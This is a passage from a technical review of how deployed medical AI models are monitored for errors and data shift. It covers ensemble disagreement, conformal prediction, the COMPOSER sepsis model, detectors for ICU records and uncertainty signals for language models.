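The product was wrong on 592 scans, and the preprint's counts imply that 532 were missed haemorrhages. If radiologists gave extra attention to every scan with any disagreement, they would review 45 percent of the scans and see 77 percent of the product's mistakes. The other 138 mistakes were on scans with full agreement, which would get no extra attention. Most involved very faint haemorrhages or features that look like bleeding, such as calcium deposits. The researchers warn that full agreement on a wrong answer could give doctors false confidence.

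The team used stricter rules for its "decreased confidence" warning to keep the number of reviews low. At least three of the five networks had to disagree with the product when it predicted a haemorrhage, and all five had to disagree with it when it predicted none. The team then resampled the scans to simulate departments where haemorrhage is less common, and assumed that radiologists would correct every mistake the monitor flagged.

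They reported the benefit as a relative gain in accuracy among predictions of the same kind, but their false-alarm rates appear to be shares of all scans. The last two columns of this table convert both to approximate counts, using the error rates implied by the preprint, so that they can be compared.

| Share of scans with haemorrhage | Product's prediction | Relative gain in accuracy | Mistakes flagged per 1,000 scans | False alarms per 1,000 scans |
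| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 30% | Haemorrhage | 4.7% | 8 | 9 |
| 30% | None | 3.4% | 23 | 11 |
| 15% | Haemorrhage | 11% | 10 | 4.5 |
| 15% | None | 1.4% | 11 | 13 |
| 5% | Haemorrhage | 38% | 11 | 1.4 |
| 5% | None | 0.41% | 4 | 14 |

By this calculation, the monitor flags about 3 to 5 percent of all scans. Fang and colleagues conclude that the gains outweigh the false alarms whenever the product predicts a haemorrhage, but only at 30 percent prevalence when it predicts none. The second conclusion is less clear, because at 5 percent prevalence radiologists would do 14 needless reviews to find about four missed haemorrhages. Some hospitals might accept that because a missed haemorrhage can be so dangerous.

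A greater limitation is that the monitor fails to find most of the haemorrhages the product misses. At 5 percent prevalence, the product misses about 20 per 1,000 scans, so the monitor finds only about a fifth of them. The share is similar at the other two prevalences. A looser rule would find more but also cause more false alarms.

The researchers checked the warnings retrospectively against the true diagnoses. No radiologist used the warnings to make decisions about patients. The researchers scored each scan separately and did not test the monitor as an alarm over time. They suggest that a hospital could track agreement by day, week or month, since a change might indicate new scanners or different patients.

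Hospitals that want to build such a monitor need labelled data. Error detection improved with more training scans, though the benefit levelled off after about 10,000. Adding networks also generally helped, up to four or five. The manufacturer had not disclosed the product's training data, so the researchers couldn't tell whether it included the public scans they used for the monitor. If it did, the product and the monitor may make more of the same mistakes.

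In the policy brief *Operationalizing Real-Time Monitoring of Clinical AI* (May 2026), Fang, Cheuy and colleagues ask policymakers to consider making performance monitoring a condition of deployment. Vendors would have to ensure that their products can be monitored, and an independent body might oversee this, since vendors are often reluctant to reveal how their models work. For radiology, the brief proposes that the American College of Radiology include real-time monitoring in the accreditation process it is developing for AI tools. The brief also reports that the monitor's performance differed by sex, age and race, but it gives no results from hospitals that have used the monitor in daily work.

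### Prostate biopsies

Conformal prediction is another way to decide which cases need human review. Olsson, Kartasalo and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating diagnostic uncertainty in artificial intelligence assisted pathology using conformal prediction*, applied it to a system that looks for cancer in prostate biopsies. If the prediction set contained only "benign" or only "cancer", the system gave that answer. If the set contained both, a pathologist would have to decide.

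They chose a confidence level of 99.9 percent and compared the results with pathologists' diagnoses:

| Test biopsies | Mistakes without prediction sets | Mistakes with prediction sets | Sent to a pathologist |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 794 from the same laboratory and scanners | 14 (2%) | 1 (0.1%) | 175 (22%) |
| 179 with unusual tissue | 44 (25%) | 3 (2%) | 143 (80%) |

On ordinary biopsies, the method sent roughly 12 correct predictions to a pathologist for each mistake it caught. The unusual biopsies included rare cancers and harmless growths that resemble cancer. Of the 108 harmless growths, the system sent 106 to a pathologist and did not classify the other two correctly. Sending unfamiliar tissue to a pathologist is safe, but the AI would save little work in a clinic that saw many such cases.

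Olsson and colleagues probably had too few calibration biopsies for a formal guarantee at the 99.9 percent level. They calibrated each class separately, using 471 benign biopsies and 366 with cancer. Under the standard rule for conformal prediction, the method can exclude a class from a set at that level only if it has at least 999 calibration examples of that class. With fewer for both classes, every set would contain both labels. A hospital therefore shouldn't treat the single mistake observed in 794 biopsies as a guaranteed error rate.

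The researchers also tested the system on images from scanners it had not been trained on. For one test, they used 449 slides scanned on two machines, training the system on images from one and testing it on images of the same slides from the other. The other two tests used 330 slides from a second laboratory and 1,220 from a hospital in Norway, both with different scanners. In all three tests, the prediction sets missed the correct label more often than the chosen error rate.

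A statistical test could detect the difference with 49 slides from the new scanner, 10 from the second laboratory or 12 from the Norwegian hospital. A laboratory could collect that many in its first days with a new machine. It is unclear from the paper whether the test compared only the system's outputs or also used the correct diagnoses. If it needed the diagnoses, it would be a quick audit rather than a label-free alarm. The study was entirely retrospective, which the researchers list as a limitation.

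The correct label is uncertain when specialists grade how aggressive a cancer is. Olsson and colleagues compared the system's prediction sets with the grades that 23 specialists each gave the same 87 biopsies. The sets included 65 percent of the specialists' individual grades at a confidence level of 67 percent, and 83 percent at a confidence level of 80 percent. A set with two grades may therefore reflect disagreement among experts.

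### Outlines of organs and tumours

Many medical models draw an outline around an organ or tumour, a task called segmentation. An outline can be slightly or completely wrong, so a hospital needs a score that ranks outlines by quality. Zenk, Zimmerer and colleagues (2024), in *Comparative Benchmarking of Failure Detection Methods in Medical Image Segmentation*, compared such scores on 3D scans of brain tumours, hearts, prostates, kidney tumours and lungs with COVID-19. They also used a simplified set of 2D brain images, to which they added artificial damage.

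Most of the 3D tests included a realistic shift. For example, the researchers trained heart models on images from one manufacturer's scanners and tested them on images from three others. All the tests were retrospective, and the researchers checked every score against outlines experts had drawn.

The best score came from agreement between the members of an ensemble. It uses the Dice score, the measure of overlap in Maganti's retina study. For two outlines A and B:

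Dice = 2 × (size of the overlap) / (size of A + size of B)

Five networks form ten pairs, and the confidence score is the average Dice over all ten. For a smaller example, suppose three networks mark regions of 100, 100 and 50 pixels. The two large regions share 80 pixels, and the small region shares 50 with one of them and 40 with the other. The three Dice scores are 0.80, 0.67 and 0.53, which average 0.67. A low average suggests that at least some of the outlines are wrong.

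This score did best overall, and the same calculation applied to repeated Monte Carlo dropout runs of one network was a close second. A common alternative, averaging the entropy of every pixel in a single network's output, was much less reliable. Pixels on the edge of an organ are often uncertain even when the outline is good, so a large organ can get a worse score just because it has a longer edge.

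On kidney tumours and COVID-19 scans, using ensemble agreement instead of average entropy raised the Dice score of the accepted outlines, averaged over all cut-offs, by more than 0.1. Part of this gain came from the better outlines ensembles produce, and part from better ranking.

The Mahalanobis distance ranked first on most datasets at finding scans that differed from the training data, but it was not among the best at finding bad outlines. The models still outlined many scans from new hospitals well, while the kidney models failed on some scans even though the test involved no deliberate shift. Jaeger and colleagues similarly found that unfamiliar inputs and wrong predictions did not always coincide in classifiers.

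Some of the more elaborate methods worked only with enough data. One trained a second network to predict the Dice score from the image and its outline. It often came third, but it did worse on the prostate scans, which had only 26 training cases, and on the COVID-19 scans. Ensemble agreement kept its lead across datasets, so it is a safer first choice for a hospital that can't test every method on its own patients.

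Agreement between the networks ranks outlines well but does not measure their true quality. On one COVID-19 scan, the average Dice between the networks was very different from their Dice with the expert's outline, possibly because the experts at that hospital drew lesions differently from those who labelled the training data. A hospital could use the score to choose which outlines to check first, but should not report it as an estimate of accuracy.

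Ensemble agreement also missed some obvious failures. On one kidney scan, the networks marked an extra kidney and masses outside the kidneys, and they agreed closely on these wrong regions. A radiologist would notice the mistake immediately, but would not see this outline if the hospital sent only those with low agreement for review.

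## How well have they worked on patient records?

Models that use patient records usually predict something that has not happened yet, such as death or sepsis (a reaction to infection that damages the organs). A doctor can't check such a prediction by looking at it, the way a radiologist can see at once that a model has outlined an extra kidney on a scan.

### How records differ from images

Patient records have many missing values because nobody measures everything in every patient. Developers often fill the gaps with the source average, which can make a patient look more ordinary than they are. For example, if the features are uncorrelated, a blood lactate three standard deviations above average adds nine to a patient's squared Mahalanobis distance from the average patient. If nobody measured that patient's lactate and the average is used instead, lactate adds nothing to the distance.

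Doctors also tend to order tests when they are worried, so the existence of a lactate result can predict illness, whatever its value. A model that learns this will overestimate risk at a hospital that tests everyone.

Treatment changes the outcomes that researchers use to judge the model. Suppose a model flags 100 patients, 40 of whom would develop sepsis without early treatment, and doctors prevent 10 of those cases. The records will show 30 cases, so the model's precision will appear to be 30 percent instead of 40. Image classifiers have this problem less often, because later treatment doesn't change whether an X-ray shows pneumonia.

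Finally, monitors can miss concept shift because a patient's data may still look familiar. Guan and colleagues attribute the drift in the nine-year study of kidney-injury models partly to concept shift and partly to prevalence shift. Monitors can also miss a loss for less obvious reasons. *Causal Parametric Drift Simulation* (2026) simulated a decline in a mental-health classifier's precision from 0.78 to below 0.70, and no drift monitor reliably signalled it. One monitor, which compared 22 features at every step, raised occasional alarms even before the drift began.

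The outcome in that study, whether a person seeks treatment, may take months to observe. An alarm based on true outcomes never sounded when those outcomes arrived a month late, but the simulation covered only about 33 days. A real hospital would eventually have received the alarm, but only after at least a month of worse predictions.

### A sepsis model that can decline to predict

Shashikumar, Wardi and colleagues (2021), in *Artificial intelligence sepsis prediction algorithm learns to say “I don’t know”*, presented COMPOSER, which aims to predict sepsis 4 to 48 hours before doctors suspect it. Every hour, it uses 40 clinical variables, such as heart rate, laboratory results and age, to produce either a risk score or the answer "indeterminate". It works in four steps:

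1. Multiply each vital sign and laboratory value, expressed as a distance from the average, by a weight that shrinks as the measurement gets older.
2. Use a small neural network to turn the results into a list of 40 numbers.
3. Compare this list with two reference sets from the training data, one of septic cases and one of non-septic cases.
4. Give a risk score if the list is sufficiently similar to either set, and otherwise answer "indeterminate".

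The weight in the first step is:

weight = 2 × [1 − 1/(1 + exp(−α²δ/24))]

Here δ is the number of hours since the measurement, and α is learned separately for each variable during training. A new measurement has a weight of 1. If α is 1, the weight falls to 0.54 after a day and 0.24 after two. The model can therefore give older results less weight without learning directly from how often staff order each test.

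The third step uses conformal p-values to compare the new list with two reference sets. For each set, COMPOSER measures how closely the new list points in the same direction as each member (their cosine similarity) and adds up the results. A low total means the case is unusual. The p-value is the share of reference cases that are at least as unusual, and COMPOSER declines to predict if both p-values are 0.05 or lower. These p-values describe the patient's features, whereas those behind conformal prediction sets describe a possible label, so the rule is closer to an out-of-distribution (OOD) score than to a confidence threshold.

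Having two sets helps because sepsis is rare. In a single set of typical patients, septic ones might look unfamiliar, and the model would decline to assess the patients it was meant to find. COMPOSER in fact declined septic hours about half as often as the others:

| Setting | Non-septic hours declined | Septic hours declined |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Intensive care | 24.6–27.8% | 12.4–13.9% |
| Emergency department | 13.6–16.1% | 6.5–9.9% |

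The ranges cover 515,720 patients in six groups from two hospital systems. In the median group, only 1.1 percent of septic patients got no prediction from COMPOSER during any of their septic hours.

If the reference sets were random samples of source cases, COMPOSER would decline at most about 5 percent of new source cases. It declined far more because the researchers selected the reference cases by how complete their data were and how well the model predicted them. "Indeterminate" can therefore mean that the patient is unfamiliar, that the record has too many gaps, or that it resembles cases the model gets wrong.

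In intensive care at the second hospital system, COMPOSER gave 0.043 false alarms per patient-hour, compared with 0.296 for a plain neural network. In a 20-bed unit, that is about one false alarm every 70 minutes instead of every 10. Abstention may explain much of the difference, but COMPOSER also treats old measurements differently, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of abstaining.

The researchers suggest that a hospital could track the weekly or monthly share of indeterminate cases and review the model when it changes, but they did not test this alarm. Across the three intensive-care groups, the share of non-septic hours classed as indeterminate varied by only about three percentage points, while false alarms ranged from 0.029 to 0.043 per patient-hour. A hospital would have to watch for small changes in the indeterminate share to detect a difference in false alarms of that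 size.

### COMPOSER in two emergency departments

UC San Diego Health began using COMPOSER in two emergency departments on 7 December 2022. A nurse who opened the chart of a patient with a risk score above a threshold saw an alert and could then contact a doctor. *Impact of a deep learning sepsis prediction model on quality of care and survival* (Boussina, Shashikumar and colleagues, 2024) compared 5,065 patients who had sepsis in the 23 months before the launch with 1,152 in the five months after it.

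The share of septic patients who died in hospital fell from 10.3 to 9.5 percent. A statistical model that adjusted for season, age, severity and other factors predicted that it would have risen to 11.4 percent without the alerts. The researchers therefore estimate that the alerts reduced mortality by 1.9 percentage points, with a 95 percent interval of 0.3 to 3.5. More than half of that estimated reduction comes from the predicted rise. Staff completed a standard set of sepsis treatments for 53.4 percent of patients, compared with a predicted 48.4 percent.

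The study was not randomised, and it had no comparison department without the alerts over the same months. Mortality fell significantly at only one of the two hospitals. The alerts could also have changed who counted as septic, because the definition requires a blood culture and at least four days of antibiotics, both of which doctors order. The departments recorded about 11 percent more septic patients per day after the launch. If the extra patients were milder cases, mortality would have fallen without the alerts saving anyone. However, severity at diagnosis was similar before and after the launch, and the extra cases may be due to the winter.

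At most, the study shows the effect of the whole programme, which included the risk score, the abstention rule, the alerts and months of staff training. It did not compare COMPOSER with a version that never abstained, so it can't show how many of the estimated 22 extra survivors, if any, survived because of the abstention rule. The rule is mainly meant to prevent false alarms, but the researchers did not evaluate how the alerts affected patients without sepsis. Each nurse received an average of only 1.65 alerts a month. Abstention may have helped keep that number low, but so did the score threshold and a rule that suppressed repeat alerts.

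The hospital relied on more conventional checks to detect performance loss. A dashboard tracked the median of every input, and staff used later diagnoses to calculate the model's sensitivity (recall) and precision biweekly. The hospital planned to retrain the model if performance fell below set limits, but had not needed to by the time the study was published. Labels are practical to collect for sepsis because the diagnosis usually follows within days, although early treatment can distort them.

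### Unfamiliar patients and confident predictions

In *Trust Issues*, Ulmer, Meijerink and Cinà (2020) tested whether models become less certain about kinds of patients absent from their training data. They used two collections of American intensive-care records: MIMIC-III, from a Boston hospital, and eICU, from many hospitals. The models predicted death in hospital from the first 48 hours of data. The inputs for each patient were 588 numbers, consisting of six statistics for each of 14 measurements in each of seven parts of that period.

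The researchers removed one group of patients from the training data, trained the models, and checked whether uncertainty was higher for that group than for other patients. They tried confidence, entropy, Monte Carlo dropout and several kinds of ensemble. These are some of the results for MIMIC-III, leaving out one Bayesian network that predicted poorly throughout:

| Group removed from training | AUROC for predicting death in that group | Did uncertainty identify the group? |
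| --- | --- | --- |
| None (all patients) | 0.84–0.85 | |
| Planned admissions | 0.86–0.88 | No |
| Black patients | 0.83–0.85 | No |
| Thyroid disorders | 0.81 | No |
| Acute kidney failure | 0.77–0.78 | No |
| Emergency admissions | 0.71–0.75 | No |
| Newborns | 0.34–0.47 | Yes |

Uncertainty did not flag planned admissions or Black patients, but this did no harm because the models ranked these patients about as well as others. It also failed to flag emergency admissions, so a serious loss of performance would have gone unnoticed. Some of that loss may come from a lack of training data, because emergency admissions made up 87 percent of the patients and the models had to learn from the remaining 13 percent. Uncertainty did identify newborns, on whom the models did worse than chance, but checking the patient's age would have identified them too.

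Ulmer and colleagues also multiplied one randomly chosen feature by up to 10,000, as a unit error might. Most of the uncertainty scores became worse at detecting the altered records as the factor grew, and many ended well below chance, meaning the models were more confident about the altered records than the original ones. This fits Hein and colleagues' finding that ReLU networks are confident far from their training data. Two methods that ignore the model's prediction, an autoencoder and a form of principal component analysis, detected the altered records better. Both compress each record to a few numbers and give high scores to records that don't fit the pattern of the source data.

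The same two methods were also best at telling the two collections apart. However, models trained on one collection predicted death in the other with an AUROC of about 0.87, slightly better than on their own test patients. An alarm triggered by the change in data would therefore have been a false alarm for performance loss.

### Choosing a detector for intensive-care records

Zadorozhny, Thoral and colleagues (2021), a team that also included Cinà, followed up with more flexible detectors in *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Medical Applications*. They used records from an Amsterdam hospital to compare six methods that score the record itself. The hospital's task was to predict whether a patient would die or return to intensive care within seven days of leaving it. The main version of the data had 49 continuous and seven categorical features.

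The researchers recommend building tests from the rules that decide which patients a model is for. They trained the detectors on eligible patients and used AUROC to measure how well each one separated eligible patients from those the rules excluded. A normalizing flow usually did best. This is a network that learns to transform the source data into a bell-shaped distribution, which lets it calculate how probable a new record is.

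| Unfamiliar group | Result |
| --- | --- |
| Patients four to five days from discharge | Near-perfect for the flow |
| Patients on drugs that support blood pressure or the heart | 0.97–0.98 for the flow |
| 130 patients with COVID-19 | Above 0.90 for the flow and above 0.70 for three simpler methods |

These numbers are much better than those of Ulmer and colleagues, but the groups were probably easier to recognise. A patient on blood-pressure drugs has very different measurements from one who is ready to leave, whereas patients with thyroid disorders or epilepsy may resemble other intensive care patients. The detectors also found patients on ventilators, even though no feature directly recorded ventilation.

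Zadorozhny and colleagues warn that a detector's results depend on the data. Flows are poorly suited to categorical features, such as diagnosis or type of admission, whose values have no natural order. Detectors can also wrongly flag patients with a rare outcome as unfamiliar. Only 4.9 percent of the Amsterdam patients died or returned to intensive care, so they advise checking that a detector does not flag this group too often. They also suggest asking doctors to examine the features that produced the highest scores.

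None of these tests measured whether predictions were worse for the flagged patients, so they support using such a detector only to enforce the limits of a model's intended use.

### Few tests through a real change

Few studies have followed such signals through a real change in a hospital and then compared them with outcomes. *Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)* describes only a few recent reports on monitoring systems in operation. One reason may be that few products come with a monitoring plan. *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* cites a review that found such plans for only 9 percent of FDA-registered AI healthcare tools.

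The study closest to this question is *Detecting and Remediating Harmful Data Shifts for the Responsible Deployment of Clinical AI Models*, which used records of 143,049 patients at seven Toronto hospitals. Its monitor, which did not use labels, detected changes in demographics, hospital type, admission source and laboratory tests. During the COVID-19 pandemic, updating the model after alarms significantly improved its performance.

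*Agentic systems in computational pathology*, a review, reports the gain over an unchanged model as 0.44 in AUROC. At face value, the unchanged model scored at most 0.56, close to guessing, so the figure may be in different units. Beating an unchanged model also doesn't show that the alarms came at the right time, because retraining at regular intervals might have helped almost as much, as it did for the gas sensors in Baier and colleagues' tests.

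There is more direct evidence on whether D3M avoids raising alarms when a model's performance is stable. Its developers compared its alarms on Canadian hospital records with the performance of a mortality model, which stayed stable. They found no natural decline in performance, so the comparison could not test whether D3M would detect one.

*Unsupervised Characterization of Temporal Dataset Shifts as an Early Indicator of AI Performance Variations* tested whether changes in unlabelled records were associated with the performance of models that predict death. It used MIMIC-IV, a later collection from the same Boston hospital. The switch from the ninth to the tenth edition of the international diagnosis codes was a major source of change and coincided with a loss of performance. This result is encouraging for alarms based on inputs, but new codes are easy to see in the data, and hospitals know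 about the switch in advance. A new treatment that saves patients whose codes and test results look like those of earlier patients would be much harder to detect.

Disagreement may also be less useful for the decision trees that many record models use. *Pitfalls of Unlabeled Disagreement-Based Drift Detection in Streaming Tree Ensembles* (2026) tested an alarm that retrains copies of an ensemble on altered predictions and compares how much their members disagree. The alarm worked well with small neural networks, but its signal was often too weak or noisy with trees that learn continuously from a stream of data. Detectron detected shifts with decision trees, so the problem may be specific to continuously learning trees or to the way this alarm measures disagreement. A hospital with a tree-based risk model would need to test a disagreement alarm on that model before relying on it.

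## Do they work for vision-language and large language models?

Most of the models described so far learned a single task from one set of labelled data. A vision-language model learns from images paired with text, and can then sort images into classes that a user describes in words. A large language model writes text of any length. Both can do tasks that have no labelled source data, so the usual alarms need to be adapted somewhat.

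### A pathology model at two new hospitals

PathGen-CLIP is a vision-language model trained on 1.6 million pairs of pathology images and descriptions. To look for tumours, a user gives it a tissue image and two short descriptions, one of a tumour and one of normal tissue. The model computes how similar the image is to each description, and the softmax function turns the two similarities into probabilities.

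In *Detecting Performance Degradation under Data Shift in Pathology Vision-Language Model*, Guan and Zhou (2026) tested the model on Camelyon17, which was not part of its training data. They took reference images from three hospitals that share a type of scanner, rather than from the training data, which buyers of a commercial product usually can't get. The shifted images came from two other hospitals, each with a different scanner. The researchers drew 20 batches of 5,000 images from each of these two hospitals, with tumours in half the images, and measured each batch's distance from the reference images. Their baseline was the average distance for batches drawn from the reference hospitals.

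| | First new hospital | Second new hospital |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Mahalanobis distance, compared with baseline | about 130 times | about 270 times |
| Change in AUROC for detecting tumours | −0.23 to −0.25 | +0.03 to +0.06 |
| Change in confidence index | −0.05 to −0.06 | +0.09 to +0.12 |

An alarm based on distance would have sounded at both hospitals, and the distance was greater at the one where the model did slightly better. Guan and Zhou therefore proposed a confidence index:

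index = (2/n) Σᵢ |pᵢ − 0.5|

Here pᵢ is the predicted probability of a tumour in image i. The index is 0 if every pᵢ is 0.5, and 1 if every pᵢ is either 0 or 1. A second version, one minus the average entropy in bits, moved in the same direction at both hospitals.

With two classes, the model's confidence is 0.5 + |p − 0.5|, so the index is twice the average confidence minus one. At the first hospital, average confidence fell by only about three points while AUROC fell by about 0.25. At the second, average confidence rose by about five points. Confidence moved in the right direction both times, whereas some satellite-image encoders stayed confident as their accuracy collapsed. But two hospitals are a small test, since a signal that rose or fell at random would get both directions right one time in four. The 20 batches from each hospital add little evidence because they share a scanner and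 a laboratory.

### What changes when the output is text

A language model generates its answer one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word. At each step it computes a probability for every possible next token. Multiplying the probabilities of the chosen tokens gives the probability of that exact wording, called the sequence probability.

The 2026 survey *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* explains that token probabilities reflect uncertainty about wording as well as meaning. If a model divides its probability between "left-sided pneumonia" and "pneumonia in the left lung", each wording looks uncertain even though both give the same diagnosis. Long answers also look less certain than short ones. If every token has a probability of 0.9, a ten-token answer has a sequence probability of 0.35 and a 20-token answer has one of 0.12.

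Unfamiliarity is also harder to define, because a general language model's training text covers so many subjects that few questions are clearly outside it. An operator could compare this month's questions with last month's, much as Guan and Zhou compared new hospitals with reference ones, but the model may answer a new kind of question well.

Four kinds of signal are available for text:

- Token entropy is the entropy of the probabilities for the next token. Commercial services typically reveal at most the 20 most probable tokens, so an operator has to ignore the rest.
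- Semantic entropy measures agreement between repeated answers. The operator asks the same question several times, and a second model puts two answers in the same group if each implies the other. The entropy of the groups is the score.
- Stated confidence is the probability of being right that the model gives when asked.
- A probe is a small classifier that reads the model's internal activations, the numbers it computes while answering. Many probes predict directly whether the answer is right. A developer needs graded answers to train one and access to the model's internals to use it.

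Suppose a model describes an X-ray ten times. It writes "left-sided pneumonia" four times, "pneumonia in the left lung" three times, "the left lung shows pneumonia" twice and "normal" once. The entropy of the four wordings is 1.28, but the semantic entropy, computed over the two meanings with shares of 0.9 and 0.1, is only 0.33. Semantic entropy excludes uncertainty about wording, but it requires generating ten answers. Like disagreement between networks, it misses any mistake that the model repeats every time.

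These scores can work much better on one dataset than on another. *The Origins of Stochasticity* (2026) reports an AUROC of 0.70 for semantic entropy on one dataset, compared with 0.68 for sequence probability and 0.58 for stated confidence. On another, semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.46, no better than guessing, and stated confidence had 0.55. Stated confidence was also poorly calibrated, with expected calibration errors of 63 and 54 points.

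### Probes on unfamiliar questions

Stacey, Orgad and colleagues (2026), in *A Robust Evaluation of Probe Robustness*, trained over 2,000 probes to find out how well they work on data unlike their training data. The probes predicted the quality of answers from two language models with 8 and 9 billion parameters. To score a probe, the researchers removed the answers it rated least reliable, a few at a time, and averaged the quality of the remaining answers over all cut-offs. They then compared this average, A, with random and perfect rankings:

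score = (A − A_random) / (A_perfect − A_random)

A perfect ranking scores 1 and a random one scores 0. The table shows results for Llama-3.1-8B, with a probe on activations from its middle layers. Sequence probability needs no training, so its score is the same in every row.

| Training data for the probe | Short answers: probe | Short answers: sequence probability | Long answers: probe | Long answers: sequence probability |
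| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Same dataset as the test | 0.63 | 0.57 | 0.32 | −0.01 |
| Mix of other datasets, some with the same task | 0.46 | 0.57 | 0.03 | −0.01 |
| One other dataset, same task | 0.26 | 0.57 | 0.07 | −0.01 |
| Several datasets, different task | 0.35 | 0.57 | 0.12 | −0.01 |
| One dataset, different task | 0.32 | 0.57 | 0.04 | −0.01 |

The probe beat sequence probability on familiar data, but on short answers it no longer did so when the data changed. Of the 11 probe-based methods tested on both models, only one beat sequence probability on unfamiliar short answers, by 0.02. On long answers, no method worked well when the data changed.

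A test on familiar data would not have revealed which probes were fragile. Moving the probe from the middle layers to the last one lowered its score from 0.63 to 0.54 on familiar short answers, but from 0.35 to −0.14 after training on several datasets with a different task. Probes trained on the new data still did well, so the activations still contained information about correctness. The relationship between the activations and correctness had changed, which for the probe is a concept shift.

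Stacey and colleagues also combined the probe with sequence probability, relying more on sequence probability as an answer's Mahalanobis distance from the probe's training data increased. For Llama, this hybrid scored 0.66 on familiar short answers and at least 0.57 on unfamiliar ones. The distance score was useful here for deciding how much to rely on each signal. The hybrid did not help with long answers, for which neither signal was reliable.

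Part of the problem is deciding what counts as a correct long answer. When a language model graded these answers instead of the usual automatic metric, the probe's result in the table's second row rose from 0.03 to 0.14.

### Comparing a probe's answer with the model's

A probe can also try to read the correct answer from the activations. Ravulapalli, Chadha and Hari (2026), in *Legible Failures*, gave language models eight made-up pairs of a noun and an action, followed by 64 random tokens, and then asked which action belonged to one of the nouns. They trained a probe to find the right action and compared its choice with the model's:

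score = +c if the probe and the model choose the same action, −c otherwise

where c is the probe's confidence. If the probe is 90 percent confident in a different action, the score is −0.9, a strong warning that the model's answer is wrong.

Across 16 models, this score detected wrong answers better than the model's own confidence did, with an AUROC 0.079 higher (95 percent interval 0.036 to 0.126). The probe's confidence alone added only 0.003. The probe sometimes finds the right action when the model outputs a wrong one, so a confident probe is not evidence that the model is right.

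The researchers tested the score under shift by freezing the probes for six models and changing the vocabulary, the kind of distracting text or the amount of it. The score's average advantage over the model's confidence was 0.12 on familiar data, 0.10 with one change and 0.07 with two changes at once. The score beat confidence for all six models when only one thing changed. With two changes, it did worse than confidence for one model, OLMoE-1B-7B, by 0.08 in one combination and 0.15 in the other.

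These results are better than those of Stacey and colleagues, but the task stayed the same and every answer was a single token. The figures are differences between two signals, so both signals could have become worse under shift while the gap stayed similar. On familiar data, the entropy of the model's answer did almost as well as the new score, and the study doesn't compare the two under shift. An operator who can see token probabilities may therefore gain little from adding a probe.

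### Agreement between fine-tuned models

Developers often fine-tune a foundation model, a large model trained on broad data, by training it briefly on labelled examples of one task. Agreement-on-the-line, which estimates accuracy from how often pairs of models agree, can give estimates that are too high for these models. Fine-tuned copies of one foundation model start from the same weights and change only slightly, so they may make the same mistakes on new data. Agreement then falls less than accuracy.

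Saxena and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting the Performance of Foundation Models via Agreement-on-the-Line*, tried three ways to make the copies differ. They gave the final layer different random starting weights, changed the order of the training examples, or trained each copy on a different random tenth of the data. The table shows how far the estimates were from the true accuracy (or F1 score, for the question-answering tasks), as a percentage of the true value. For example, an estimate of 44 percent when the true figure is 40 percent is a 10 percent error.

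| Shift | Random final layer | Random order | Random tenth of data |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CIFAR-10, corrupted images | 14.6 | 37.0 | 35.9 |
| Questions about Amazon reviews | 6.3 | 10.3 | 16.2 |
| Questions about Reddit posts | 3.5 | 9.6 | 13.9 |
| Sentence pairs from another dataset | 11.7 | 15.4 | 15.5 |

Only randomly initializing the final layer reliably made the agreement line match the accuracy line. This worked even when the researchers trained only that layer, which makes each copy a linear classifier on fixed features. Baek and colleagues had found no such match for linear models trained directly on images.

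Fine-tuning several different foundation models also adds variety. On language tasks, models from the GPT, OPT and Llama families all fell on the same line. Image models may not, because earlier work found that models pretrained on different images can lose different amounts of accuracy under the same shift.

With a varied collection of models, the agreement estimate for questions about Reddit posts was off by 3.6 percent, compared with 19.1 percent for average thresholded confidence (ATC) and 30.9 percent for average confidence. ATC was closer on some other shifts, including newly collected ImageNet photographs. The main comparison excluded every shift on which agreement did not closely follow a line, including Camelyon17 (R² of 0.59) and ImageNet photographs with simulated glass blur. On the blurred photographs, the agreement estimate was off by 74 percent and ATC by 16 percent. A sensible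 rule would be to use ATC when agreement does not closely follow a line.

The method was unreliable for foundation models used without fine-tuning, which is how PathGen-CLIP was used at the two new hospitals. Saxena and colleagues did not test the method on long generated text.

### One wrong answer or a worse service

An operator also needs to know whether wrong answers have become more common across a whole service, but there is much less evidence that these signals can detect such a change.

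In the closest test, *Entropy Sentinel*, Memoli Buffa and Del Corro (2026) summarised the token entropies of each answer in a few statistics, such as the average and the maximum, and trained a small classifier on these to predict whether the answer was right. They averaged its predictions over a group of questions to estimate accuracy. They trained the classifier on two sets of mathematics and science questions, one easy and one hard, and estimated accuracy on eight other sets. The average error ranged from 3 to 15 percentage points across nine language models.

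The classifier's ability to separate right from wrong answers was almost unrelated to the error of these group estimates. It could be close to guessing on individual answers and still estimate a group's accuracy well, because its errors cancelled out in the average.

The choice of training questions also mattered. With only one set, the median error was 20 to 27 points, depending on the model. ATC, using the highest token entropy in each answer, had a median error of 8 points across all choices of training questions, compared with 13 for the classifier. Detecting a five-point fall in one service would be harder, because these tests compared sets of questions that differ widely in difficulty.

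The researchers also tried to estimate the scores that another language model gave to real conversations, but the estimates closely followed those scores for only four of the nine models. Even a close match would not prove that users were getting good answers, because such scores substitute for the judgement of users or experts, as the review *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production* (2026) points out.

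Şenol (2026), in *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning*, tested whether continuous alarms could detect a decline in accuracy within a single conversation. Three language models tracked changing facts, such as the stock in a warehouse, over 100 turns. Accuracy fell from about 0.6 to 0.1 within 20 turns, although the questions did not become harder. Agreement between repeated answers fell much less, and the reasoning behind them became more similar. A model that has made a mistake can build on that mistake consistently. CUSUM, ADWIN and three other detectors gave no reliable early warning across the models, though only one model had complete data for the signals from repeated answers. A single conversation also provides little evidence, and the monitors could detect only very large drops.

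The model behind a hosted service may change without notice. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) describes hourly checks of 189 live services over more than four months. Each check compared the probabilities of a single output token with earlier ones. The checks detected at least 37 likely changes. Monitoring one service this way would cost about 14 cents a year at the prices the researchers used. But token probabilities can change when a model improves as well as when it gets worse.

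*Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* combines a few human labels with labels from a second language model to track the error rate of a question-answering model. The experiment deliberately lowered the deployed model's performance by adding questions it could not answer. The monitor bounded the true error more tightly when the second model was more accurate.

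## Can any alarm without labels be guaranteed?

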